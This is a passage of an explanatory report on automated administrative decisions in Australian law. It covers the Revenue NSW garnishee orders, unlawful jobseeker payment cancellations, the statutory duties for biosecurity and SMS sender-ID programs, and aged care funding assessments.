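In May 2021, Revenue NSW responded by adding five traffic lights to the report, including two on whether seizing property or charging land would be preferable. It also added a statement that the approving officer confirmed that the legal precondition was met. The NSW Crown Solicitor's Office advised that more lights would not be enough, and that the report should explain how the checks supported the decision.

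The March 2022 version, reproduced in the NSW Ombudsman's *Appendices*, explained what every green light meant. The officer also had to tick a box confirming that they had read the report, knew the lights did not bind them, and were satisfied the Act authorised enforcement against each person listed.

In May 2023 Emmett, now advising with Erin O'Connor Jardine, concluded that the process still did not comply, because ticking the box did not show that officers understood how the program worked or what information it left out. Revenue NSW suspended the system and sought advice from the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton SC. In August 2023 he and Zelie Heger reached the opposite conclusion.

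They disagreed mostly about how much the Act leaves to the official. Emmett thought that the officer had to choose between a garnishee order and the other two kinds of enforcement. Sexton and Heger thought that the Act allowed this choice but did not require officers to consider it every time. In their view, an officer mainly had to be satisfied of a plain fact, that the fine was unpaid 21 days after the Commissioner's direction. This fact was the same for everyone in the batch, so one process of reasoning could cover them all. Officials often rely on written briefs from staff, and Sexton and Heger saw no difference in principle between such a brief and a report prepared by a program.

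Sexton and Heger also advised that a ticked box would be initial evidence that the officer had read and understood the report. Anyone challenging an order would have to prove otherwise, for example by showing how little time the officer had spent on it. They saw no legal limit on the size of a batch, but warned that a court might find it "artificial" to suggest that one person could reason about thousands of people at once.

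### What the Ombudsman found in 2024

The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, adopted the Solicitor General's opinion where the two sides differed, partly because no court had decided the issue and agencies can reasonably rely on the Solicitor General. He made a different finding for each stage of the system.

| Period | What an official did before orders went to the major banks | Finding on fines |
|---|---|---|
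| January 2016 to March 2019 | No approval | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | Approved the traffic-light report | Wrong, but not shown to be unlawful |
| From March 2022 | Ticked a box confirming three statements, then approved | No adverse finding |

"Wrong" is a category in the Ombudsman Act for bad administration that may still be lawful. Miller applied it to the middle period because the report gave officers no clear and complete basis for their decisions and did not fully record them. Revenue NSW argued that its officers were trained, understood the preconditions and had only a simple decision to make. It also argued that a poor form does not prove that the person using it failed to think. Miller accepted the second point and had no testimony from the officers to contradict the agency, so it remains unclear whether they reasoned at all before approving the orders.

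Miller did criticise one part of the Solicitor General's reasoning. Sexton and Heger had argued from the high volume of decisions that Parliament did not intend officers to examine each file. Miller pointed out that the automated system produced this volume, so using it to interpret an Act from 1996 would be circular. The minister who introduced the bill had not mentioned garnishee orders and had talked about seizing property, which staff have to do one person at a time.

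The NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all the recommendations. Johnston defended the technology in *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, arguing that artificial intelligence had helped the agency divert vulnerable people from enforcement. In September 2023 the agency was planning to restart the system after making the adjustments the Solicitor General had suggested.

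In April 2024 the Fines Act still did not expressly authorise automation. In 2020 the Ombudsman had asked counsel whether an amendment would help, suggesting section 6A of the federal social security law and a South Australian fines Act as possible models. Counsel thought Parliament could, for example, replace the requirement that an official be "satisfied" with a purely factual condition.

A court may never settle the matter, because few people have a reason to sue. Even if a court overturned a garnishee order, the person would still owe the fine.

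### What the approving official could decide

Spending ten seconds on each person in the March 2020 report would have taken an officer more than 20 hours. Even on the Solicitor General's view, the officer was deciding whether to trust the process that had selected these people, not assessing each of them. An officer who does that well can stop a faulty batch, but this doesn't help someone whose file contains an unusual circumstance unless one of the program's criteria covers that circumstance.

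The people who wrote the rules had the most influence over individual cases. Subject experts drafted the rules, analysts and programmers turned them into code, and an executive director approved them, with no formal delegation for this work. These staff decided that the program would target bank accounts ahead of other assets, pursue debts as small as A$20, and exclude people above a certain vulnerability score.

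An approving officer could see little of this. For example, the officer would see a green light whichever cut-off the agency used for the vulnerability score. The agency's explanatory notes and the Ombudsman's 2024 report put the cut-off at 35%, but a sample approval form dated 12 December 2022 and a statement of facts covering 2020–22 put it at 85%. The agency had changed the information the model used, so the scores may not be comparable. If they are, the higher cut-off would protect far fewer people.

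The same form listed a 14-day setting for the time since the transport sanction, next to an explanation that at least 21 days had passed since the Commissioner's direction. Both could be true, because a sanction takes effect some time after the direction. An officer had to be satisfied that enough time had passed, but could not be sure without knowing how the program counted the days.

Changes to the rules helped people most. Complaints fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 40 in 2018–19, and the approval step existed for only the last few months of that period. The Ombudsman attributed the fall mainly to the minimum balance and the vulnerability model. The approval step was a response to doubts about legality, and there is no evidence that it spared anyone hardship.

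One of Miller's recommendations is that if a person has made a submission to Revenue NSW, the agency should either handle the case manually or flag it in the report, so that the officer reads the submission before making the order. The officer would then consider that person's case individually, in a process that otherwise deals with people only as a batch.

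## Jobseeker payments: a program out of step with the law

Officials at Revenue NSW approved thousands of garnishee orders at a time, but in the federal system that penalises jobseekers, an officer looked into each case before a program cancelled the person's payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still found the cancellations unlawful, because Parliament had amended the Act in 2022 and the agencies had not updated the program.

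### How the Targeted Compliance Framework works

People who receive JobSeeker Payment, and some people on other benefits, must do tasks in return, such as agreeing to a job plan, applying for jobs and attending appointments. The government calls these mutual obligations. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set out what happens to people who miss them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules, Services Australia pays the benefits, and contracted employment services providers set most people's tasks and report failures.

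A person who misses a task can have their payment suspended until they get back in touch and do what the provider asks. They then receive the withheld money in full. If they do not reconnect within four weeks, section 42AM of the Social Security (Administration) Act allows their payment to be cancelled. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), commissioned by DEWR, counted about 195,000 people with suspended payments in the last quarter of 2024, roughly 30% of those with obligations.

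Repeated failures lead to a separate series of penalties. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews them, and after five, Services Australia assesses whether they can do what their plan requires. If they cannot, their demerits return to zero. Otherwise they enter the Penalty Zone, where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation, after which the person has to reapply and go four weeks without payment. In most cases this is the person's eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*.

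### From "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Act provided that the Secretary "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amending Act then changed "must" to "may". From then on, the officer who decides for the Secretary also had to consider whether the penalty was an appropriate response in that person's circumstances.

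The program did not include that step. Since 2018, it had cancelled payments immediately when a Services Australia officer recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the Penalty Zone.

| Officer's finding | Act before 8 April 2022 | Act from 8 April 2022 | What the program did throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable excuse | Payment continues | Payment continues | Payment continues |
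| No reasonable excuse | Officer must cancel | Officer may cancel, after considering the circumstances | **Cancelled immediately** |

Suppose a jobseeker forgot a morning appointment and turned up the same afternoon. The government's explanatory memorandum gave a similar example of a case that called for flexibility. If the officer did not accept forgetting as an excuse, the old law required cancellation, but the new law let the officer decide that four weeks without income was too harsh. The program cancelled the payment under both laws.

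The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found these cancellations contrary to law. The program prevented officers from exercising the discretion, and the officers did not try to exercise it. Section 6A could attribute the cancellation to the Secretary, but nobody had considered whether to cancel, as the Act now required. No court has ruled on the point, but Simon Duggan, the current Secretary of DEWR, has called the decisions unlawful.

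The program cancelled payments 985 times between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. In roughly the same period, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them after speaking to the jobseeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published in December. Officers used their judgment in assessing jobseekers' excuses, but the process did not require them to decide anything else.

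### Why testing did not catch the error

Before each release, DEWR tested its software to check that the code matched the business rules, the instructions programmers work from. Those rules still reflected the old law, so a program that cancelled the payments of every jobseeker who had no reasonable excuse would pass the tests.

The Ombudsman's guide tells agencies to test from the legislation upwards each time they modify a system, and to keep monitoring its decisions afterwards. Here the law changed but the program's cancellation rule did not, so a test triggered only by software changes would never have run. Someone needed to work out the correct results again from the amended Act, as the 2004 principle on updating implies. The correct result for "no reasonable excuse" was now for the program to stop and show the officer a further question.

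Under the Migration Act's definition of a working program, the jobseeker payments program would arguably have stopped functioning correctly on 8 April 2022. The agencies instead judged it by whether it worked as they had designed it to.

### Who was meant to notice

DEWR's policy staff, then in its predecessor department, asked for the amendment to make the law better fit existing practice. Services Australia already reinstated payments quickly if it accepted an excuse soon after a cancellation. The memorandum to the bill said the government expected no changes to processes, which gave the policy staff some support. But it also said the Secretary could decide not to cancel where cancellation was "not the appropriate response". The words Parliament enacted created a broad discretion, whatever the government expected.

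The policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR told the Ombudsman that nobody had considered the amendment's legal effect on automated cancellations, and that the lawyers had never designed it "to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came closest to catching the error. In April 2021, a year before the law took effect, its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" after seeing a draft of the bill, and called it "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia had identified no impacts. The bill went to Parliament a month later. Services Australia had no record of how it had concluded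 that there were no impacts, and the Ombudsman thought it had accepted DEWR's account too readily.

DEWR also said it had consulted the Attorney-General's Department, among others, but gave the Ombudsman no evidence of this. Other agencies would not have known about the program unless DEWR had told them.

After the change took effect, the agencies updated one legal instrument made under the Act but not their procedures, policies or software. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but they assumed the automated step was lawful, so they were unlikely to question it.

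The people who lost their payments also had little chance of spotting the problem. Services Australia's template cancellation letter said they had no reasonable excuse, without explaining why, and put their review rights in small print at the end. It did not say that the officer could have left the payment in place.

As another safeguard, the 2022 Act required the Secretary of DEWR to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules to ensure fair treatment of people who use digital employment services. The draft framework included quality assurance for automated processes. DEWR worked on it through 2022 and 2023, then postponed it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would be consistent with the government's wider work on automation. The Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later.

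### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice on it, and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 and received the final advice that September. The Ombudsman was not sure that DEWR should have paused the cancellations at the first warning, but thought the March draft had given it enough to act on. By waiting, DEWR left jobseekers to bear the risk that the decisions were invalid.

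DEWR did not announce the pause. It briefed the Ombudsman's staff in late November 2024 and mentioned the problem the next day in a note to its published data. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning at least some people that their next failure could lead to cancellation, seven months after such cancellations had stopped.

Stopping the program also proved difficult. In September 2024 DEWR paused a different set of cancellations, those under section 42AM for not reconnecting within four weeks. The software had been counting the four weeks from the notice of the failure instead of the notice to reconnect, which gave people two days too few. After the pause, another 45 people still lost their payments. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. Deloitte found that DEWR had not had enough controls to prevent automated processing that conflicted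 with its decision to pause.

### What the review of the software found

Deloitte examined DEWR's system between December 2024 and June 2025 and could not give assurance about the decisions it produced. Over the years, programmers had handled changes by writing special cases directly into the code, bypassing the component meant to hold the rules. This left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code and no record of which rule each part carried out. Without the readable, labelled rules that McMillan had recommended, nobody could reliably find all the code that an amendment affected.

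The review also looked at errors unrelated to the 2022 amendment, which had affected at least 1,326 people. DEWR had called them IT defects, but Deloitte found that the largest group of errors, and one other, came from design flaws dating from 2018, and that the code was working as its designers had specified. Those errors had, for example, kept some people in the Penalty Zone too long. DEWR's IT staff had identified one of them in April 2020, but DEWR did not release a fix until 2023, and the fix caused a new error that penalised 73 people.

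The review did not cover Services Australia's systems or how officers made decisions, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Deloitte later admitted that some of its footnotes and references were wrong, and DEWR published corrected versions. A separate legal review examined whether DEWR's decisions complied with the law. DEWR went on to pause more of the framework, and by July 2025 it had paused every payment reduction and cancellation for missed obligations.

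| Section | Penalty | Paused | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42AF(2) | Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| 42AM | Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| 42AH | Cancellation after losing a job through one's own actions | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| 42AF(2) | Reduction for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
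| 42AG | Suspension or cancellation for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Suspensions resumed 26 October 2026, cancellations still paused |

### Compensation for a decision nobody made

To compensate the 964 people, DEWR tried to work out who would have kept their payment if an officer had exercised the discretion. It repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the agencies' records, and invited the others to send more information. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each.

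DEWR reasoned that the compensation scheme covers actual loss, and a person whose payment an officer would have lawfully cancelled arguably lost nothing. The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People had to find evidence about events up to three years old and make a separate claim for other losses, such as the cost of borrowing to pay bills. DEWR's first letter did not say when the cancellation had happened. DEWR's test is also hard to apply, since a reviewer has to guess what an officer would have decided with information that nobody collected at the time. The agencies caused that gap, so it seems wrong for jobseekers to bear the consequences.

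The December 2025 report also showed that First Nations people made up 46% of those who had lost payments, but on average only 16% of the people using the same employment services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

The Ombudsman traced part of the problem to human decisions made long before the program acted. In the third quarter of 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people who had reached five demerits with a provider and found that 51% were not capable of meeting their job plans. Most of those findings relied on information the person had only just disclosed. An extra question at the end of the process would not make up for a poor record of someone's circumstances, because the officer would use that record to exercise the discretion.

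### What has restarted

Before the October 2026 restart, DEWR cleared everyone's recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions. DEWR says the software now uses the correct dates for the four weeks, and that provider staff must complete training before they can use the compliance functions. People have five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage before their payment is suspended.

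Welfare groups on DEWR's advisory group for the framework objected in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), saying that DEWR had not answered their questions and that more than 80,000 payments had ended under these rules in the year before the pause. DEWR had argued in *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* that many of these people may not have been harmed, because most of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. But a job three months later does not show that someone had an income in the weeks after the cancellation, and even a small minority of 80,000 is a lot of people.

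The Antipoverty Centre also says the resumed cancellations happen without human oversight. DEWR's outline of the new process describes notices, deadlines and training but does not mention an officer deciding each cancellation. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), Duggan promised "enhanced human decision making" for the provisions that are still paused, including section 42AF(2), and expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027. The government has committed to involving humans in key parts of the process and to using discretion properly where the law requires it. If DEWR does this by adding a box for officers to tick, it will face the question that divided the lawyers in New South Wales, whether a tick shows that anyone thought about the case.

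DEWR and Services Australia have also agreed a protocol on who must consult whom when legislation changes, which addresses the 2021 misunderstanding. DEWR began inviting more people to claim compensation in October 2026, and now uses its own data to identify those most likely to be eligible. It consulted the public on a draft Digital Protections Framework in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required one, and was still considering the responses in late October.

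## Biosecurity and SMS sender registration: duties written into the statute

When the law on jobseeker penalties changed in 2022, section 6A did not require anyone to check that the program still matched the law. Parliament has included such duties in some newer provisions that authorise automated decisions. A 2021 amendment to the Biosecurity Act requires the official in control of a program to take reasonable steps to keep its decisions sound. A 2024 Act on text-message senders adds duties to notify, publish and report, and the Attorney-General's Department cites it as an example of "a more complete set of safeguards".

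### The biosecurity provision

The *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021* added section 541A to the Biosecurity Act, which deals with pests and diseases that arrive with ships, aircraft and goods. The section lets the Director of Biosecurity, who is also the secretary of the agriculture department, arrange for programs under the Director's control to make decisions that biosecurity officers would otherwise make.

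A program can apply only the provisions that the Director has listed in a legislative instrument, a kind of subordinate law that Parliament can disallow. The instrument also sets out who may use the program and on what conditions. Section 6A does not require such an instrument.

The Director also has continuing duties to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program's decisions are consistent with the objects of the Act, such as managing biosecurity risks, and that each decision rests on grounds on which an officer could have made it.

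Officers often have to suspect something before they can use a power. Section 541A lets a program decide "without any state of mind being formed", so the grounds for suspicion must exist, but no officer has to form the suspicion. For biosecurity, this settles the question raised in *Pintarich* about powers that depend on what an official believes.

The wording may also excuse too much. In 2022, an officer could lawfully have cancelled some people's jobseeker payments because they had no reasonable excuse. If a similar section had applied, the program's cancellation of those payments would arguably have had sufficient grounds, even though nobody had considered whether the penalty was appropriate.

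The deeming rule treats a program's decision as the Director's, but not as one the Director made personally, so the decision can still be reviewed internally in the usual way. A program's decision has no effect to the extent that it conflicts with an earlier decision a person made about the same thing.

The provisions that the Director may choose from include powers to order the treatment or destruction of goods, as Petrie (2020) notes in *Bills Digest No. 77, 2019–20*, a Parliamentary Library briefing. The government did not intend to automate decisions that need the Director's written approval, such as destroying high-value goods, but Petrie found nothing in the bill to prevent it.

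### What the program asks of arriving ships

So far the Director has authorised only a narrow use of automated decisions. The *Biosecurity (Electronic Decisions) Determination 2023*, which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as still in force, covers four powers to require information or documents. Ships' masters and agents may use the program as well as officials. They must have reasonable grounds to be satisfied that what they enter is true, and they must enter it accurately.

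According to the Director of Biosecurity's *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2024), the operator of a commercial vessel submits a report before arrival, and the program compares it with business rules on the type of vessel, where it has come from and when it will arrive. In the 2022–23 season, for example, a vessel from a country with the brown marmorated stink bug, due between 1 September and 30 April, could meet the criteria for a pest questionnaire, which the program would then require the operator to complete. A biosecurity officer reads the answers and decides what to do about the vessel.

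According to the Director, the reasonable steps include:

- reviewing the business rules and keeping the old versions;
- auditing decisions against both the law and the rules;
- keeping a record of every decision, including those that officers replace;
- training users so that they can explain a decision to the person affected.

The Director also considered the business rules before making the arrangement, and there is rarely a record of the named official doing so. But the Act does not list any of these steps, so a later Director could choose different ones.

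The Director is too confident in claiming that entries with errors will not meet the rules, and that the program will therefore not process them automatically. The rules would catch a blank field or an impossible date, but if an agent enters the wrong port, and that port exists, nothing obvious would stop the program from processing the entry. The audits include checks on whether users' information is true, which is a better safeguard against this kind of mistake.

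The duty about the Act's objects can cover faults that a test of legality would miss. If the stink bug spread to another country and nobody updated the criteria, the program would not request information from some ships. Each omission might be lawful, but together they would leave a biosecurity risk unmanaged.

### The SMS register and section 484K

A sender ID is the name that appears at the top of a text message in place of a phone number. Scammers imitate the sender IDs of banks and government agencies. In 2024 people reported 77,365 SMS scams to the Scamwatch service, with losses of more than A$14 million, according to an explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation.

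The *Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024* required the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) to set up a register of sender IDs. An organisation applies for approval to take part, then applies to register its IDs. Since 1 July 2026, messages from unregistered IDs carry the label "Unverified", according to the customer notice in MRI Software's *ACMA SMS Sender ID Regime*.

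Section 484J lets the Chair of ACMA arrange for programs to grant or refuse both kinds of application and to send the notices. The programs operate under the Chair's "oversight" rather than "control". That word by itself may demand less of the Chair, because oversight suggests watching more than directing. The deeming rule treats the program's actions as ACMA's own.

Section 484K requires the Chair to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program does only what ACMA could validly do itself, and regulations can add specific steps. The explanatory memorandum to the bill gave the example of a program that nobody updates after the legislation changes, which is what happened with jobseeker payments. The duty would also apply to a case like Robodebt, because a Chair who ignored legal advice that the program's decisions were probably invalid could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable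 steps.

The Chair can delegate the power to arrange for a program to a senior executive, but the new Part contains no power to delegate the duty in section 484K. Under the Biosecurity Act, the Director can delegate both the power and the duties to a senior executive. Neither Act requires any of these people to have technical knowledge.

The 2024 Act also requires more openness than section 541A:

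- If a program decided an application, ACMA's notice to the applicant must disclose this.
- The Chair must publish a statement on ACMA's website listing the provisions that programs apply.
- ACMA's annual report must give the number and kinds of decisions it replaced, and the kinds of program decisions it found to be incorrect.

ACMA's *Notice about use of computer programs for SMS Sender ID Register decisions* is the required website statement. It records that on 31 October 2025 the Acting Chair arranged for programs to approve applications that meet objective criteria, but not to refuse any. As with visas, the Act allows automated refusals, but the agency has chosen not to use them.

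### Replacing a wrong decision

Both Acts contain a substitution power, and neither limits it to changes that favour the applicant, as migration law does.

| | Biosecurity Act, section 541A | Telecommunications Act, sections 484J and 484K |
|---|---|---|
| Who may substitute | A biosecurity officer | ACMA |
| Grounds | The decision is inconsistent with the Act's objects, or another is more appropriate | The decision is not correct, or the program accepted an ID that impersonates someone |
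| Deadline for substituting | None | None |
| When the new decision takes effect | Not specified | The day of the program's decision, unless ACMA specifies another day |
| Notice to the person affected | Not specified | In writing, within 14 days of the substitution |

The biosecurity grounds are wider because officers have discretion, so a lawful decision may not be the best one. The Director gives the example of a ship that loses communications and can't report that someone on board is ill. The program receives no update, so it does not require medical details. An officer who learns of the illness can substitute a decision to require them.

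The 14-day limit in the SMS scheme applies only to giving notice, and ACMA can correct a decision months or years later. Suppose a program accepts a small business's sender ID on 1 March, and on 1 June ACMA concludes that customers would mistake it for a bank's. If ACMA substitutes a refusal that day, it has until 15 June to notify the business. Unless ACMA specifies another day, the refusal takes effect from 1 March, so in law the ID was never accepted. These sections do not protect a business that relied on the registration in the meantime, though it can seek merits review of the new decision.

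### The committees' objections

Two Senate committees, one for bills and one for legislative instruments, check whether new laws give officials powers that are too broad or too loosely defined. Both have objected to programs exercising discretion, because this risks fettering it.

In its *Delegated Legislation Monitor 4 of 2024*, the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation accepted, as an exception, that automation may suit a narrow discretion if the decision-maker must apply objective criteria. The committee questioned the biosecurity determination in 2024, and InnovationAus' *Senate sounds warning after ministers add new robo-powers* described this as part of a warning about matters that call for case-by-case decisions.

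In the replacement explanatory statement, registered that June, the Director concedes that all four powers are discretionary, but argues that the program can still use them because the decisions depend on objective data and do not need evaluative judgment. This argument is convincing for a pest questionnaire, since a ship either meets the criteria or does not, and an officer makes the decisions that follow. It would be much less convincing for an order to destroy someone's goods, which Parliament also allowed the Director to automate.

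The government had made a bolder argument for the original bill, suggesting in an explanatory memorandum quoted by Petrie that programs may sometimes appropriately fetter discretion because importers want fast and predictable clearance. But the discretion also exists to protect farmers and the environment, and they may benefit when an officer notices something unusual. Queensland's agriculture department supported the bill but wanted frequent spot audits and no automation for high-risk imports, neither of which section 541A requires. In February 2021 the House of Representatives voted down a Labor amendment that would have left the bill unchanged but urged the government to limit automation to simple, uniform cases, according to They Vote For You's *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Bill 2019* (2021).

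The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills welcomed most of the SMS bill's safeguards in *Scrutiny Digest 8/24* (2024). Its main concern was that the government had promised not to automate discretionary decisions, but the bill did not say so. ACMA would also set the registration criteria later, so the committee could not tell whether they would require judgment. The communications minister replied, as summarised in *Scrutiny Digest 9/24* (2024), that ACMA "must" approve or refuse each application according to whether it meets the criteria, and promised that these would be objective, such as a limit on the number of characters in a sender ID. The committee still thought the limit on automation belonged in the bill, since nothing prevented ACMA from adopting a subjective criterion, but it took the matter no further.

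The text of the Act supports the committee. It expressly allows ACMA to set criteria for keeping out IDs that impersonate someone, and it defines such an ID by what a reasonable person would be likely to believe. This test is evaluative, and the word "must" does not remove the need for judgment, because someone still has to decide whether the criterion applies. ACMA's present arrangement avoids the problem, but the Chair could change it without asking Parliament.

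### Whether anyone can enforce the duties

The Scrutiny of Bills committee also objected to section 484K(3), under which a failure to take reasonable steps does not make the program's decisions invalid, because it thought this weakened the duty. The government said that a program can reach a valid decision even if its supervisor has been careless, and that validity should depend on the decision itself.

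The clause is reasonable for individual applicants. Without it, a company could lose a correct registration because the Chair had not tested the program properly. An applicant can still challenge an unlawful refusal, because the clause does not make an invalid decision valid. The drawback is that people who challenge a decision in court have little reason to prove that the supervision was poor, since this would not help them win.

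Section 541A has no equivalent clause, so a court would have to decide whether Parliament meant a breach to invalidate a decision. Even if it did, one wrong decision would not prove that the Director had failed to take reasonable steps. The person affected would probably need the department's test and audit records to prove that failure.

A court might also declare that an official had breached the duty, or order the official to carry it out. But "reasonable steps" leaves the official a wide choice of methods, so a court would probably intervene only if the official had done very little. Neither section sets a penalty for neglecting the duty.

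In the SMS scheme, an applicant can seek merits review of a refusal without showing any breach. Decisions to accept an ID are also reviewable, which may help an organisation that a new ID imitates. According to the Director, no merits review is available for the four automated biosecurity powers, because asking for information is only a preliminary step that does not itself affect anyone's rights. Yet under two of those powers, a person who ignores a request can face up to two years in prison. A court decides any penalty. Judicial review remains available, but it would be slow for a ship that needs to enter port.

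Parliament has a more direct means of enforcement, since either house can disallow a biosecurity determination and so stop the automation it permits. But the Migration Act determination on critical technology study was exempt from disallowance, and the SMS arrangement cannot be disallowed because the 2024 Act provides that the arrangement is not a legislative instrument.

For the SMS register, Parliament will instead have the figures in ACMA's annual reports. These will be hard to interpret because the Act does not require ACMA to report how many decisions it audited.

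## Aged care: assessors who cannot override the result

Since 1 November 2025, a program has decided how much government funding older Australians get for ongoing help at home. An assessor still interviews each person but cannot raise a result they think is too low. The *Aged Care Act 2024*, which took effect that day, includes most of the safeguards in the law on SMS sender IDs. Those safeguards are meant to catch unlawful decisions, but a funding level can be lawful and still leave someone without enough care.

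### From interview to funding level

The government introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool on 1 July 2024 to collect more complete information about older people, according to *New tool to improve aged care assessments*, a media release from Wells, then the aged care minister. The assessors who use it work for organisations that won A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Non-clinical assessors can do home support assessments, and clinical assessors do comprehensive ones. They record answers in an online portal or an app, or on paper to type up later (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Assessor Portal User Guide 6*, 2026).

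The questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The tool also contains 11 clinically validated tests, such as a depression scale and a memory test designed for Aboriginal people in the Kimberley, which assessors use when someone's situation calls for them.

A rules-based program then works out the funding in three layers. Officials described these layers in internal papers from October 2025, released as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first is what the person can do, the second is how well the person's needs are already met, and the third is "compounding factors" that make the person's care more complex than that of people in a similar position. The third layer uses regression equations, formulas that weigh several factors together.

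The result is one of eight levels of the Support at Home program, a place in an older program for people with lower needs, or no ongoing home support. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can mean a difference of A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an article by The Conversation republished by the Hindustan Times. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

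In aged care, an assessor gathers the facts and a program decides, which reverses the roles in many automated systems. The assessor's judgment affects the result only through the answers, for example when they choose whether to test someone's memory.

### Why the result binds the assessor

Section 78 of the Act requires the System Governor, the secretary of the department, to set a person's level in accordance with the criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules 2025. Section 81-10 of the Rules contains the criteria for home support. Department officials told assessment organisations that these criteria do not allow an assessor to recommend, or a delegate to approve, an ongoing level different from the program's.

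The Rules, rather than the automation, therefore prevent assessors from overriding the result. An official who worked out the level by hand would have to follow the same criteria, so switching off the program would not give anyone discretion.

The software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. Under the assessment manual that the department released on 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect, assessors may use the function only to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor use of the function and raise any other overrides with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

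Assessors had expected to keep more freedom than this, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026). The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade publication, described the loss of the override as an unexplained last-minute change to the Rules. The *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires a Senate committee to review some of the Rules, including those on subsidies, but not those on classification.

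Section 582 lets the System Governor arrange for the use of programs under the System Governor's "oversight" and treats what they do as the System Governor's own action. Only senior executives can make the arrangement on the System Governor's behalf, and the Act does not require them to have technical knowledge. Before delegating other powers to someone outside the public service, however, the System Governor must consider whether that person has suitable qualifications or expertise.

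The government has given inconsistent accounts of who makes the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), which the Act requires it to publish, states that classification decisions for ongoing home support are automated. In March 2026 Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said that a delegate "signs off" on the classification and priority, according to the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026). The deeming rule applies if the statement is right, but if the minister is right, a delegate makes the decision and can decide only whether to accept the result.

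### What a review can change

Several provisions allow officials to correct a classification. Whether they help depends on why the level seems wrong.

| Why the level seems wrong | What the System Governor can do |
|---|---|
| The assessor recorded a wrong answer | Must change the decision, once satisfied that the assessment was inaccurate |
| The program misapplied the Rules | Must change the decision if satisfied it was incorrect, or may substitute another |
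| The program applied the Rules correctly, but the level does not suit the person | Nothing, on the department's reading |

The duty in section 83 to change an incorrect decision is stronger than its equivalent in migration law, where the minister need not even consider correcting a program's mistake. But both section 83 and the substitution power apply only when the decision is incorrect. Unlike a biosecurity officer, the System Governor cannot substitute a different result merely because it would be more appropriate. This limits the reassurance in *Automating administrative processes*, a public guide to the law from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, that the System Governor can always override an incorrect action.

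A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider, and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. A reviewer can find, for example, that the assessor misunderstood how much help the person needs to get dressed. But reviewers have to apply the Rules too, because they are law and not just department policy, which tribunals can sometimes depart from.

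The third layer may be open to challenge. An official pointed out in October 2025 that the regression equations are not in the Rules. The Act lets the System Governor derive the method from a population study named in the Rules, so an applicant might argue that the department derived it wrongly. Few people could have made that argument before October 2026, when the department first published details of the calculation.

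Greg Pugh, a department official, told a Senate inquiry that the department had registered around 800 requests for internal review since 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Reviewers had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives a later count of 989 requests, of which reviewers had finished 606. There were 170 requests in 2024–25.

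Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so only a small share of people seem to ask for a review. Some may not ask because they don't know how the program reached its answer and so can't see what to challenge. The 13% does not show that the other levels suited the people who received them, because reviewers could change a level only if it was wrong under the Rules.

### The case for consistency

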